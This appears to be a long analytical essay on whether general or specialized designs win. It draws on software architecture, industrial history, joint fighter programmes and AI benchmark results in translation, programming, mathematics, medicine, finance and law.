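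These companies accepted more coordination between programs so that their teams would have to coordinate less. If two hundred teams work on one program, a mistake by any of them can delay everyone's release. With separate services, each team releases when it is ready. The benefit depends on having many teams, and Atlassian itself says that a company with a single product may not need microservices.

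The best-known reversal came from Amazon Prime Video in March 2023. One of its teams had built a tool that checked live video streams for faults. Each fault detector was a separate function on Amazon's cloud. A service called Step Functions controlled when the functions ran, and the intermediate results went to Amazon's online storage. According to The Stack's *Amazon Prime Video team throws AWS Serverless under a bus*, the tool hit a hard limit at about 5% of the load the team expected. DevClass' *Reduce costs by 90% by moving from microservices to monolith* identifies Step Functions as the bottleneck. The team moved all the detectors into one process so they could pass data through memory, and Virtualization Review (2023) quotes the team's report that infrastructure costs fell "by over 90 percent".

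The detectors did little work and exchanged a lot of data, so most of the bill was for coordination. The case is therefore good evidence about coordination cost, but weaker evidence against microservices in general. Adrian Cockcroft, a former cloud architect at Netflix, points out that the team reused most of its code, and he describes the result as one long-running microservice rather than a monolith. The change also affected only one tool within Prime Video. The team had built the first version quickly and learned from it which boundaries between components were expensive. Cockcroft considers this the right order.

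Istio, a widely used tool for managing microservices, went the same way in 2020, when its developers merged several parts of its control software into one program. Nabor Mendonça and colleagues explained in *The Monolith Strikes Back* (2021) that the same people usually installed and ran all the parts together, so nobody gained from being able to update them separately. But documented reversals are rare. Nuthalapati cites a 2024 review by Su, Li and Taibi that lists cost, complexity, scalability, performance and a poor fit with the organization as the reasons for going back, but *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) counts only four cases in it. In a 2024 industry survey, 80% of respondents were running Kubernetes, the standard tool for managing many small programs, up from 66% a year earlier. Kubernetes users don't all have microservices, and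 companies rarely publicize a retreat, so neither number is a good measure of how many companies are adopting microservices compared with how many are abandoning them.

Sometimes developers can avoid the choice. The banking platform comes in one edition with separate services and another that combines them into three larger programs, so a small bank doesn't have to run dozens of services. Google's Service Weaver lets a developer write one program and decide later whether to run it in pieces. Both keep the parts separate in design, which preserves the option value that Baldwin and Clark described. They can then remove the boundaries at run time when they aren't needed.

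### Machine tools

The metalworking industry solved a related problem in the nineteenth century, when customers in different trades wanted machines suited to their own work. Until about 1840, American textile mills and gun makers mostly built their own machinery. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, a 1963 article by the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, describes how this changed. Guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars have little in common as products, but making any of them involves cutting, drilling, milling and grinding metal to a precise shape. Rosenberg called this *technological convergence*. As a result, a firm that had solved a machining problem for one trade could sell the solution to another.

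In the early 1860s, a gun maker needed a better way to cut the spiral grooves in drill bits. Brown & Sharpe designed a "universal" milling machine for the purpose, and makers of sewing machines and many other products soon bought it too. Because many industries needed the same techniques, the total market grew large enough for machine tool companies to specialize in one or two types of machine.

Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applies this history to computing and emphasizes the pool of knowledge that competing suppliers built. The general layer in this case was a set of skills rather than a single machine. The nearest equivalent in AI would be knowledge of how to train models, which carries over between projects whether the models are broad or narrow.

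Suppliers could not specialize or standardize as much as they liked. The historian John K. Brown studied American makers of machine tools, locomotives and stationary steam engines from 1850 to 1925. He found that customers had enough influence over designs to prevent full standardization, but fully custom designs were difficult to produce, so most firms settled somewhere in between.

Market size determined how specialized a machine could be. Ford made millions of identical Model T cars, so it could justify a machine that drilled 45 holes in an engine block from four sides at once, whereas a repair shop needed one drill that could make any hole. Ford's approach became a burden when the product changed. In 1927, its factories stopped production for about six months to re-equip for the Model A.

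### From one engine to a motor on each machine

A nineteenth-century factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. The whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was working, which wasted energy. Owners accepted this because small steam engines were very inefficient, as BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains.

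Small electric motors worked nearly as well as big ones, so factories no longer had a good reason to rely on one engine. The change still took decades, from 1880 to 1930 according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). Many owners began by replacing the steam engine with a single large motor and keeping the shafts and belts. Some then gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually engineers put a motor on each machine. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of American factories' mechanical power in 1899 and more than three quarters by 1929.

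The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He argued that the largest gains came from redesigning factories, which owners were reluctant to do while their old buildings and equipment still worked. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around the shaft, and could stop one machine for repair without stopping the others. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links the new layout to a sharp acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War. David and Wright found that the layout saved fixed capital as well as labour.

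The deciding condition was again coordination cost, here the cost of distributing power. Wires carried power more cheaply and flexibly than shafts. But dividing the work among small motors was worthwhile only because they, unlike small steam engines, were almost as efficient as large ones. A team of small AI models would have the same advantage if each did its part almost as well as a large model.

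Advocates of a single large system can also cite this case. While factories were dividing up their drive systems, electricity generation was becoming more centralized. A factory in 1929 might have had hundreds of motors, each suited to its own machine, but it increasingly ran them all on a general supply of power bought from a utility with a few enormous generators.

### Joint fighter aircraft

Governments have repeatedly tried to save money by giving several armed services the same aircraft. The largest attempt is the F-35, which the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps all fly. *The Department of Defense Should Avoid a Joint Acquisition Approach*, a study by the research organization RAND for the Air Force, compares four joint aircraft programmes with four that served a single service. Nine years after full-scale development began, the estimated cost of developing and buying the aircraft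 had risen by an average of 65% for the joint programmes and 24% for the single-service ones.

RAND estimates that two services could save at most 20% of those costs by sharing an identical fighter. If two separate fighters were initially expected to cost $100 billion, a joint one would cost $80 billion at best. After average cost growth, the separate fighters would cost $124 billion and the joint one $132 billion. Sharing spare parts and maintenance wouldn't make up the difference, because it would save only about 3% of running costs, and RAND calculates that a typical joint programme would need to save over 10%.

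For the F-35, RAND had to invent the alternative, since nobody built three separate fighters to compare it with.

| F-35 cost relative to three separate fighters | At the start of development | Nine years later |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and buying the aircraft | 25% lower | 10% higher |
| Whole life, including running costs | 16% lower | 65% higher (37% on another assumption) |

RAND chose assumptions that generally favoured the F-35, including that the three imaginary fighters would not share a single part. For the 37% figure, RAND assumed that the three fighters' running costs would grow as much as those of the F-22, an advanced Air Force fighter, had grown after 14 years. Still, most of the gap in whole-life cost comes from running costs, and RAND did not investigate why the F-35's had risen so much. The lower figure of 10% is better evidence about the cost of a shared design. The sample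 is also small, with four programmes of each kind, and one of the joint programmes was the V-22, a tilt-rotor aircraft that would have been difficult for a single service too. RAND's data end in 2011, but the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that the expected cost of sustaining the F-35 fleet had risen from $1.1 trillion to $1.58 trillion in five years.

Conflicting requirements were a major cause of the trouble. The Marine Corps wanted an aircraft that could land vertically, which requires a large fan behind the cockpit. The Navy needed bigger wings for landing on carriers, and the Air Force needed neither. RAND reports that the planners wanted the three versions to be 80% common. In 2016 the general in charge of the programme put the actual figure at 20 to 25%. Congress had also ordered a common fighter in the early 1970s, but the services ended up with the F-16 and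 the F/A-18, which have nothing in common. RAND recommends joint programmes only where the services have identical and stable requirements.

Shared aircraft have worked when one service designed the plane and another adopted it later. The Navy developed the F-4 for its own use, and the Air Force then bought it. RAND excludes the F-4 from its joint programmes because one service designed it alone, but in practice it became a general aircraft. The designers never had to satisfy two customers at once, and the Air Force could judge whether the finished product was good enough. General AI models are closer to the F-4 in this respect, since a law firm that buys access to one had no say in its design.

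Besides cost, RAND was concerned that a design flaw in a shared fighter could ground every service's fleet at once, and that having fewer types of fighter would give commanders fewer ways to respond to a surprise. When the Soviet-built MiG-15 appeared in the Korean War, the Air Force had four kinds of jet fighter and could quickly upgrade the one that came closest to matching it, the F-86.

### Specialists on a general layer

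Most of the cases about scope have a general base with specialized parts built on it, so both sides of the AI debate can cite them.

| Case | General layer | Specialized part | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word processing | Personal computer | Writing software | Shared components |
| Smartphones | Phone and its operating system | Apps, camera parts | Convenience of one device |
| Databases | Tables and SQL | Column stores | Shared components; market size |
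| Machine tools | Metalworking techniques | Machines for one operation | Market size |
| Electric drive | Power supply | Motor for each machine | Coordination cost |
| F-35 | Engine, cockpit and software | Three airframes | Conflicting requirements |

The number of wins for general and specialized designs therefore depends on which layer is counted. Stonebraker and Pavlo could call data warehouses a victory for SQL, and a maker of column stores could call them a victory for specialists, while agreeing on all the facts. A forecast about AI has the same problem if it doesn't specify the layer. For example, when a company tunes an open-weight model to read insurance claims, both the general model and the specialized one gain a user.

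The cases are more informative about which specialized products general ones will absorb. General products absorbed music players, navigation units and vector indexes because their makers could add these functions cheaply and customers already had the general product. Large cameras and column stores survived because they needed a different underlying design, with a bigger lens or another way of storing data. By that test, an AI product that is a frontier model with some instructions about contracts is like the navigation unit. A protein-structure predictor, with its own training data and network design, looks more like the large camera.

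The test is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. In 2009 Garmin could have correctly argued that a navigation unit had a better antenna and a bigger screen than a phone, but those advantages didn't save it. Stonebraker and Çetintemel had a sound explanation of why specialized database engines win, but they had trouble predicting where they would. Their list of markets where such engines might be worthwhile included data warehouses, text search, scientific data and XML, a format for documents. Data warehouses turned out as they expected. Text search still often runs on separate systems, but the leading relational databases now have search features of roughly the same quality. Scientific databases remain a niche, and XML databases never displaced relational ones.

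## Case histories within AI research

AI research has produced specialized designs that had good arguments behind them until something more general came along. The best-known account of this history is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and reward). Sutton argues that general methods win "by a large margin" in the end.

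### The bitter lesson, premise by premise

Sutton's argument starts from the price of computing, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have today's computers, so they have often tried to improve AI programs by building in what they know about the subject. Sutton observes that this always helps in the short term, but that the gains eventually level off and the built-in knowledge can even hold back progress. In his account, the breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which uses much more computing through search (trying many possibilities) or learning (adjusting a program to fit data).

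Building human knowledge into an AI system gives it a roughly fixed advantage, like the speed of a specialized chip, and methods that keep improving will eventually overtake it. Sutton doesn't say how long this takes. A chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, while Go took another 20 years. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and the field then changed gradually over decades. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other human-defined features.

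Sutton picked these four cases because they are prominent, and didn't look for fields where built-in knowledge had lasted. The winning systems also kept some built-in knowledge. IBM's Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine, evaluated positions using thousands of features that its designers had chosen with help from grandmasters. Still, the shift away from built-in knowledge in all four fields is hard to dispute.

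Sutton's lesson is about methods, though people often stretch it into a claim about models. Deep Blue searched with 480 chips designed for chess and could do nothing else. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by one general method, but the company trained a separate network for each game. AlphaFold also applies general learning methods to a single job. Sutton's essay supports a forecast that one general *model* will win only if computing spent on some tasks also improves performance on others. Sutton doesn't argue for that premise, which has held in some fields but not in others.

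### Translation

Google Translate began in 2006 as a pipeline of separate components that matched phrases between languages, put them in order and scored the result for fluency. In 2016 Google began to replace the pipeline with a single neural network trained from input to output. In Google's own human evaluations, the network made about 60% fewer errors on average. The structure went from compound to monolithic, but the scope stayed the same, because the network still only translated.

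The scope changed with language models. In 2025, human judges at WMT, the field's main annual contest, rated Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro the best system. It won in 14 language pairs, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). Translations by human professionals reached the top group in only 6 of 15. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) adds that dedicated engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below language models on every task.

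A specialist, Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, would have won on automatic scores. It came first in all but one language pair on that measure but did considerably worse with the human judges. Automatic scores are poor at comparing good translations. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested older scoring programs on sets of eight translations from the 2025 contest. For English to Chinese, the program that agreed most with human judges picked the best translation 14% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random guess.

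Specialists did better in 2026. In that year's human evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average rank of 4.8, a specialist called Qwen-MT-Lumen 6.8, and GPT-5.5 8.6, where lower is better (LLM Reference, *Best LLM for translation*, 2026). Lumen has only 14 billion parameters. Wang, Liu and colleagues built it by training a general Qwen model further on translation, using a second general model to score its attempts and a third, larger one to teach it to follow instructions (*Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*, 2026). The ranking doesn't cover every strong general model, since WMT (2026) had planned to collect fewer proprietary systems than before.

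Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) describes a specialized translation model whose largest version uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. Among models that answered without writing out any reasoning first, this version had the highest average score, 88.5 out of 100, just ahead of the general Qwen3.8-Max at 88.0. General models that reasoned first often did better, including GPT-6.1 Sol at 92.1. Older translation services from Microsoft and iFlytek scored 71 and 73. Two language models did the scoring, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also took first place when it reasoned. In a separate check, the scoring method agreed with experts about which of two translations was better only 60% of the time (individual human annotators averaged 55%). The half-point lead over Qwen3.8-Max is therefore not meaningful, though the leads of 15 points or more over the older services probably are.

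General models now outperform networks trained only to translate, but small specialists tuned from general models come close to the best systems at a fraction of the running cost. On easier texts, the difference in quality now hardly matters. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) describes WMT24++, a widely used older test set, as mostly "solved" by the top systems.

### BloombergGPT

In March 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data, announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. About half of the training text was financial, including company filings and news that Bloomberg had collected over decades. The model beat open models of roughly similar size on financial tasks, but OpenAI had released GPT-4, a general-purpose model, two weeks earlier.

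Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared the two models' scores. GPT-4 answered about 76% of questions correctly in conversations that required arithmetic with figures from company reports, while BloombergGPT answered 43% correctly. GPT-4 was also better at judging whether financial news was positive or negative. BloombergGPT scored slightly higher at picking out names in financial agreements, with 61 to GPT-4's 57, but a much older statistical method trained only for that task beat both with a score of about 83.

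The comparison between BloombergGPT and GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of scope, though people often cite it as a defeat for specialization. By outside estimates, OpenAI used roughly a hundred times as much computing on GPT-4 as Bloomberg did on its model. BloombergGPT beat general models closer to its size on finance tasks. Bloomberg was at a disadvantage because it had a financial company's budget for one internal project, while OpenAI could spread the cost of GPT-4 over customers in every industry. Later developers of specialized models have mostly avoided this disadvantage by tuning a general model, so newer tests in finance, medicine and law often compare a general model with specialized versions of itself.

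### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives secondary-school students six programming problems worth 100 points each, with up to 50 submissions per problem. In 2024, OpenAI entered a specialized system, o1-ioi. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company trained o1, a general reasoning model, further on programming and designed a selection procedure for it by hand. The system split each problem into its subtasks and generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. It ran the candidates on 256 test inputs written by the model, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, and submitted the most promising ones from the best groups.

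At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of OpenAI's o1 with specialized training and a hand-designed procedure for selecting submissions earned 213 points, an average result among the contestants. Choosing fifty submissions per problem at random would have earned 156. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer model trained with more reinforcement learning, and used no procedure designed for the olympiad. It scored 396, above the gold threshold of about 360. On Codeforces, a contest website with chess-style ratings, the specialized training and selection had raised o1's rating from 1673 to 2214, and o3 reached 2724 without them.

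o3 was both a stronger model and a less specialized system than o1-ioi. OpenAI didn't report what o3 would have scored with the o1-ioi procedure, so we can't tell whether the procedure no longer helped at all or just wasn't needed for a gold medal.

Results from NVIDIA suggest that such procedures still help a great deal. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) tuned a large general model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, on answers to contest problems. The tuned model then worked in rounds, each time writing 200 programs per problem, submitting ten varied ones and using the scores to write the next 200.

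| System | Contest | Points | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, 50 submissions | 2024 | 213 | About 360 |
| o1-ioi, 10,000 submissions | 2024 | 362 | About 360 |
| o3, 50 submissions | 2024 | 396 | About 360 |
| Nemotron Ultra, one program per problem | 2025 | 273 | 438 |
| The same model after tuning | 2025 | 304 | 438 |
| Tuned model with five rounds of feedback | 2025 | 502 | 438 |
| Contest version, run live | 2026 | 535 | 361 |

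The live run in 2026 beat the best human score of 498, though it was unofficial and used up to 760 of NVIDIA's newest GPUs. The system was specialized, but specialization accounted for little of its score. On the 2025 problems, tuning added 31 points and the rounds of feedback added 198. The team made further adjustments specifically for the 2026 contest, but these may have added nothing, since five later runs without most of them scored between 495 and 546.

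Tuning mattered much more for a small model. It raised the score of Nemotron-3-Nano, which uses 3 billion parameters at a time, from 130 points to 291. The best source of training answers for the large model was GLM-5.2, a general Chinese model that outscored the specialist NVIDIA trained on its answers. On single attempts at the 2025 problems, GLM-5.2 earned 66% of the points and the specialist earned 59%.

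### The Mathematical Olympiad

Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems on the 2024 problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check each step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for one problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Together the systems scored 28 out of 42 points, according to IT-Online, one point short of gold.

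A year later, general reasoning models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. In a post that Willison quotes, Alexander Wei of OpenAI attributed the company's result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing at the time of answering, rather than "narrow, task-specific methodology". Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* traces OpenAI's model to a three-person team that had set out a few months earlier to train a model to think on its own for hours.

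These models were less general than the products people could buy. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, calls Google's entry a custom research model, and Google had given it good solutions to other problems and some general hints. According to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad*, none of the publicly available models that researchers tried on the same problems scored above 13, and a bronze medal required 19. Specialized formal systems were also still in use. The start-up Harmonic also reported solving five of the six problems in 2025, with proofs that Lean had checked.

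By July 2026 the olympiad had become too easy to distinguish the strongest AI systems from one another. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

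### Where specialists have lasted

General models haven't displaced specialized systems in protein structure, weather forecasting, chess or the control of fast machinery, though Sutton's lesson has mostly held within these fields. AlphaFold 2, from 2020, learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, and its designers built a good deal of geometry into the network. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, replaces much of that geometry with a more generic method and also covers DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, but it still predicts only molecular structures.

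Weather forecasting changed in a similar way. Forecasters had relied on physical equations that took a supercomputer to solve. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a network trained on 39 years of past weather. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip and beat the leading European forecast on about 90% of the test measures. Since February 2025 the European forecasting centre has run its own learned model alongside its physical one. As Sutton would expect, learned models gained on those with built-in knowledge, but these learned models were specialized for weather.

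Stockfish, the leading chess engine, added a small neural network in 2020, and its developers removed the last of its hand-written rules for judging positions in 2023. Stockfish examines millions of positions a second on a home computer. When the Google-owned site Kaggle held a chess tournament for general models in August 2025, o3 won, and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen said it played at roughly the level of a casual club player. General models have improved a lot since then, but one that reasons in words has no prospect of examining millions of positions a second for the same money.

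Speed is an even stricter limit in control systems. In 2022 DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory used a small network to shape the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. Even the Taalas chip, which has a language model wired into its circuits, would produce fewer than two tokens between adjustments.

Specialized systems may have survived in some fields because the data are unlike ordinary text, because the systems can practise on a simulator or exact rules, or because speed or cost is strictly limited. Each explanation looks convincing if we consider only the fields where specialized systems survived, so the table also includes three where general models caught up.

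| Field | Data unlike text | Simulator or exact check | Speed or cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Yes | No | Loose |
| Weather | Yes | Partly | Moderate |
| Chess | Partly | Exact | Strict |
| Plasma control | Yes | Approximate | Very strict |
| Translation | No | No | Moderate |
| Programming contests | No | Exact | Loose |
| Olympiad mathematics | No | Exact | Loose |

Being able to check answers exactly doesn't keep specialized systems ahead of general ones. AlphaProof could check its proofs in Lean and o1-ioi could run its programs, but general models also benefited, because their developers could use checkable problems for reinforcement learning. The form of the data better distinguishes the fields where specialized systems have stayed ahead from those where they haven't. Translation, programming and mathematics all use written symbols, and general models are trained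 on an enormous amount of these, so training on other text helps. Such training seems to help very little in predicting the positions of a protein's atoms.

This pattern rests on only seven cases, which are roughly classified. It may also be temporary, since the developer of a general model could add protein structures or weather records to its training data. If such a model matched AlphaFold, that would mean unusual data had only delayed general models. Limits on speed and cost should last longer. For example, even a general model that had learned all about plasma might respond too slowly to control it.

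### General models in compound systems

Most of the winning "general" models were parts of larger systems. Even for o3's IOI score, OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most compute. The model had also learned to write slow but simple programs to check its fast ones. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes how gpt-oss-120b, a general open-weight model, reached a gold-level score on the 2025 problems with a system that generated, grouped and ranked large numbers of programs.

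The same thing has happened in translation. For the 2026 contest, Wu and colleagues used two general models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each wrote a draft and revised it seven times. Gemini then compared the drafts in pairs, judging each pair in both orders because model judges tend to favour one position. One text took 16 drafts and 142 comparisons. In tests on sets of eight earlier translations, Gemini picked the best one 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian. Both rates are better than chance, but they leave most of the potential gain from the extra drafts unused.

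The objection is therefore correct, and these cases are not evidence that one model working in a single pass beats everything else. But the objection doesn't count against Sutton, because generating a thousand programs and testing them is a kind of search, and he named search as one of the two methods that scale with computing. He also predicted that procedures designed by hand will give way to ones that models learn, and the way o3 checks its own programs is a good example. But Ficek and colleagues still gained 198 points from a procedure that people designed, so that shift was far from complete in 2026.

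These cases also don't support the forecast that developers will assemble teams of specialists. Nearly all the extra calls went to the same model or to another general one. Only Google's old translation pipeline and the pairing of AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry divided the work among different specialists, and systems built around a single model beat both.

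## Tests of specialized models against general ones

Two large tests of medical AI from 2026 can both be right despite seemingly opposite results, because they compared medical models with different general models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that medically tuned models outperform the general models their developers started from, which shows how much the medical training helped. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest general models of the day consistently outperform medical ones, which matters more to a hospital choosing a product. In finance, BloombergGPT similarly beat general models near its size but lost to GPT-4.

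### Medicine

Yan and colleagues collected 2,756 cases in English and Chinese from four online medical communities. They turned the replies of verified physicians into 16,702 criteria that add or subtract points. For example, a model loses points for recommending antibiotics for a virus. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked first of 38 models, earning an average of 39.2% of the available points. The best medical model, Baichuan M3 from the Chinese company Baichuan, earned 25.6%.

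The word "consistently" overstates this result, because Baichuan M3 also beat Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3%. Google's medical model MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%, almost as high as the general Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4%. Yan and colleagues see this as a sign that medical tuning makes small models efficient. But Google hasn't published the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both models scored too low to be much use to a patient.

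GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, did the grading. Its scores correlated only moderately with physicians' scores (0.54 on a sample of 50 cases), and it might have favoured other OpenAI models. But Warner and colleagues found a similar order on their open-ended tasks, where an OpenAI model usually shared the grading with one from Google or xAI. GPT-5.2 came first, GPT-5.1 second, Baichuan M3 third and Gemini 3 Pro eighth.

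*Medmarks* combines 30 existing medical tests and ranks models by how often they outscore one another. The table gives these win rates before and after medical training.

| Medical model | General starting point | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 → 0.378 | – |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 → 0.502 | – |
| Baichuan M2 | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.500 → 0.552 | – |
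| Baichuan M3 | Qwen3 235B | 0.603 → 0.598 | 0.516 → 0.568 |
| *Best general model* | | 0.663 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 0.639 (GPT-5.2) |

Medical training clearly helped the two MedGemma models. The gain for Baichuan M2 is harder to interpret, because M2 reasons in writing before it answers and Qwen 2.5, the model it was built from, doesn't. A newer general model, Qwen3 30B, narrowly beat M2 on the checkable tasks, though M2 did better on the open-ended ones. Warner and colleagues report a gain from 0.517 to 0.552 for another medical model, AntAngelMed, in their text but give win rates of 0.487 and 0.489 in a table, so the true gain may be close to zero.

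Medical training may add little to the strongest models because they already have most of the relevant knowledge. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify the errors in each leading model's 100 worst cases. Gaps in knowledge accounted for at most about 8% of the errors. Between 35% and 48% came from failing to apply the facts to the patient, such as overlooking another illness that ruled out the usual treatment. It isn't obvious that training on more medical text would fix these failures.

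### Jargon, laboratory science and tax law

Tuning can even make a model worse in the field it was tuned for. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version that other researchers had tuned on medical text. When the models had to pick the right definition of a medical term from five options, the general model scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference within the margin of error. When they had to decide whether a word in a patient's record was jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand, the general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

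UltraMedical made 368 errors on the jargon task that the general model avoided, and in 367 of them it labelled an ordinary word as jargon. It was also overconfident. Keng and Sun found that a small set of internal components pushed it towards the jargon label, and reducing their influence closed the gap with the general model. The tuning apparently made the model too quick to label words in clinical records as jargon, without erasing any of its knowledge. The comparison covers only one pair of small models, and judging what laypeople understand is a small part of medicine.

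*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra and microscope images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science models averaged 25.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9%. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes some of the general models they tested. A bigger weakness is that all four science models belong to one family, Intern, so their low average may reflect one developer's shortcomings. The results also don't show that scientific training hurt the models, because the researchers didn't test the same models without it.

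A specialized model did better in German tax law. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) added new layers to an existing model and trained only those layers, partly on tax law. The resulting model, with 28 billion parameters, earned 28% of the marks on 115 university exam questions. Qwen2.5-72B, a general model more than twice as large, earned 19%. Wind and colleagues conclude that training in the field matters more than size. But DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, earned 39%, and the test included no other general model known to be close to that size.

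SteuerLLM was also trained for this kind of exam, because Wind and colleagues generated its training material from past exams. A tax adviser who has to keep confidential files on a modest office computer would still have good reason to prefer it to a general model of the same size, but an adviser who can use any model would do better with the large general one.

### Bridgewater's document filters

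The investment firm Bridgewater built a specialized model that beat the frontier models. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from June 2026, describes six routine tasks in which analysts filter documents, such as deciding whether a news article is worth an investor's time. A small company's share offering is financial news, but it rarely matters to a firm that invests based on whole economies.

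When the prompt only stated each task, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT agreed with Bridgewater's investors about half the time. Detailed instructions from the investors raised agreement to the mid-70s, and the best frontier model reached 78.2%. Automatic methods of improving the prompt brought no further gains. The investors wanted at least 80% agreement before they would trust a system in their daily work.

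Bridgewater decided to tune a model instead, which required thousands of correctly labelled documents. It first bought labels from non-experts, and many were wrong. Paying experts to check every label would have been expensive, so Bridgewater trained a model on the purchased labels and tested it on the same documents. If the model's answer differed from the label it had been trained on, either the document was difficult or the label was wrong. Bridgewater sent only those documents to its experts, and it kept a separate set for the final test.

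It then trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight general model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning. A standard method helped a great deal but still left the model below 80%. Bridgewater got past that threshold with three changes:

- It gave the model one batch of examples from each task in turn, instead of mixing the tasks within each batch. This improved accuracy by 12.1%, perhaps because the tasks had been interfering with one another.
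- It changed the formula that converts rewards into adjustments of the parameters, which improved accuracy by 10.1%.
- It regularly made the best version so far the "teacher" and penalized the model for drifting too far from it. This added 3.1% compared with using the untuned model as the teacher throughout.

The tuned model agreed with the investors 84.7% of the time. It made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model and cost 13.8 times less per task.

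Bridgewater supplied the labels, designed the test and published the result with Thinking Machines Lab, which sells the training service Bridgewater used. The newest GPT model named in the result is GPT-5.4, although OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5. Bridgewater argues that newer models weren't improving much at these tasks, because GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only marginally more accurate. That is a short trend for predicting how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do, and they would have to gain 6.5 percentage points to close the gap.

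The test also counts an answer as correct only if Bridgewater's own investors would have given it. A frontier model's answer about an article could differ from theirs and still be sensible. Matching the investors is the right standard for a tool Bridgewater will use itself, but the result doesn't mean the tuned model knows more about finance.

### Harvey's three legal models

Harvey, a start-up that sells AI software to law firms, has worked on specialized legal models at least three times. According to Sacra's *Harvey at $75M ARR*, general models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all overtaken the first of these by 2025 on a test Harvey wrote. Harvey then stopped presenting itself as a company with its own legal model and concentrated on workflows that combined other companies' models.

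For the second attempt, in 2026, Harvey worked with Fireworks, a company that trains and runs open-weight models. They used Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, in which an agent reads a client's documents and writes a document such as a memo or a marked-up contract. The agent passes a task only if its work meets every one of dozens of criteria. Fireworks ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on tasks from the benchmark, kept the attempts that met the criteria, and trained the model further on those. The results below are from a sample of 100 tasks.

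| System | Tasks passed | Share of criteria met | Cost of all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 86% | $75 |
| Kimi K2.6, tuned for law | 15 | 88% | $84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 89% | $560 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 91% | $954 |
| GLM 5.1 with Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | – | $368 |

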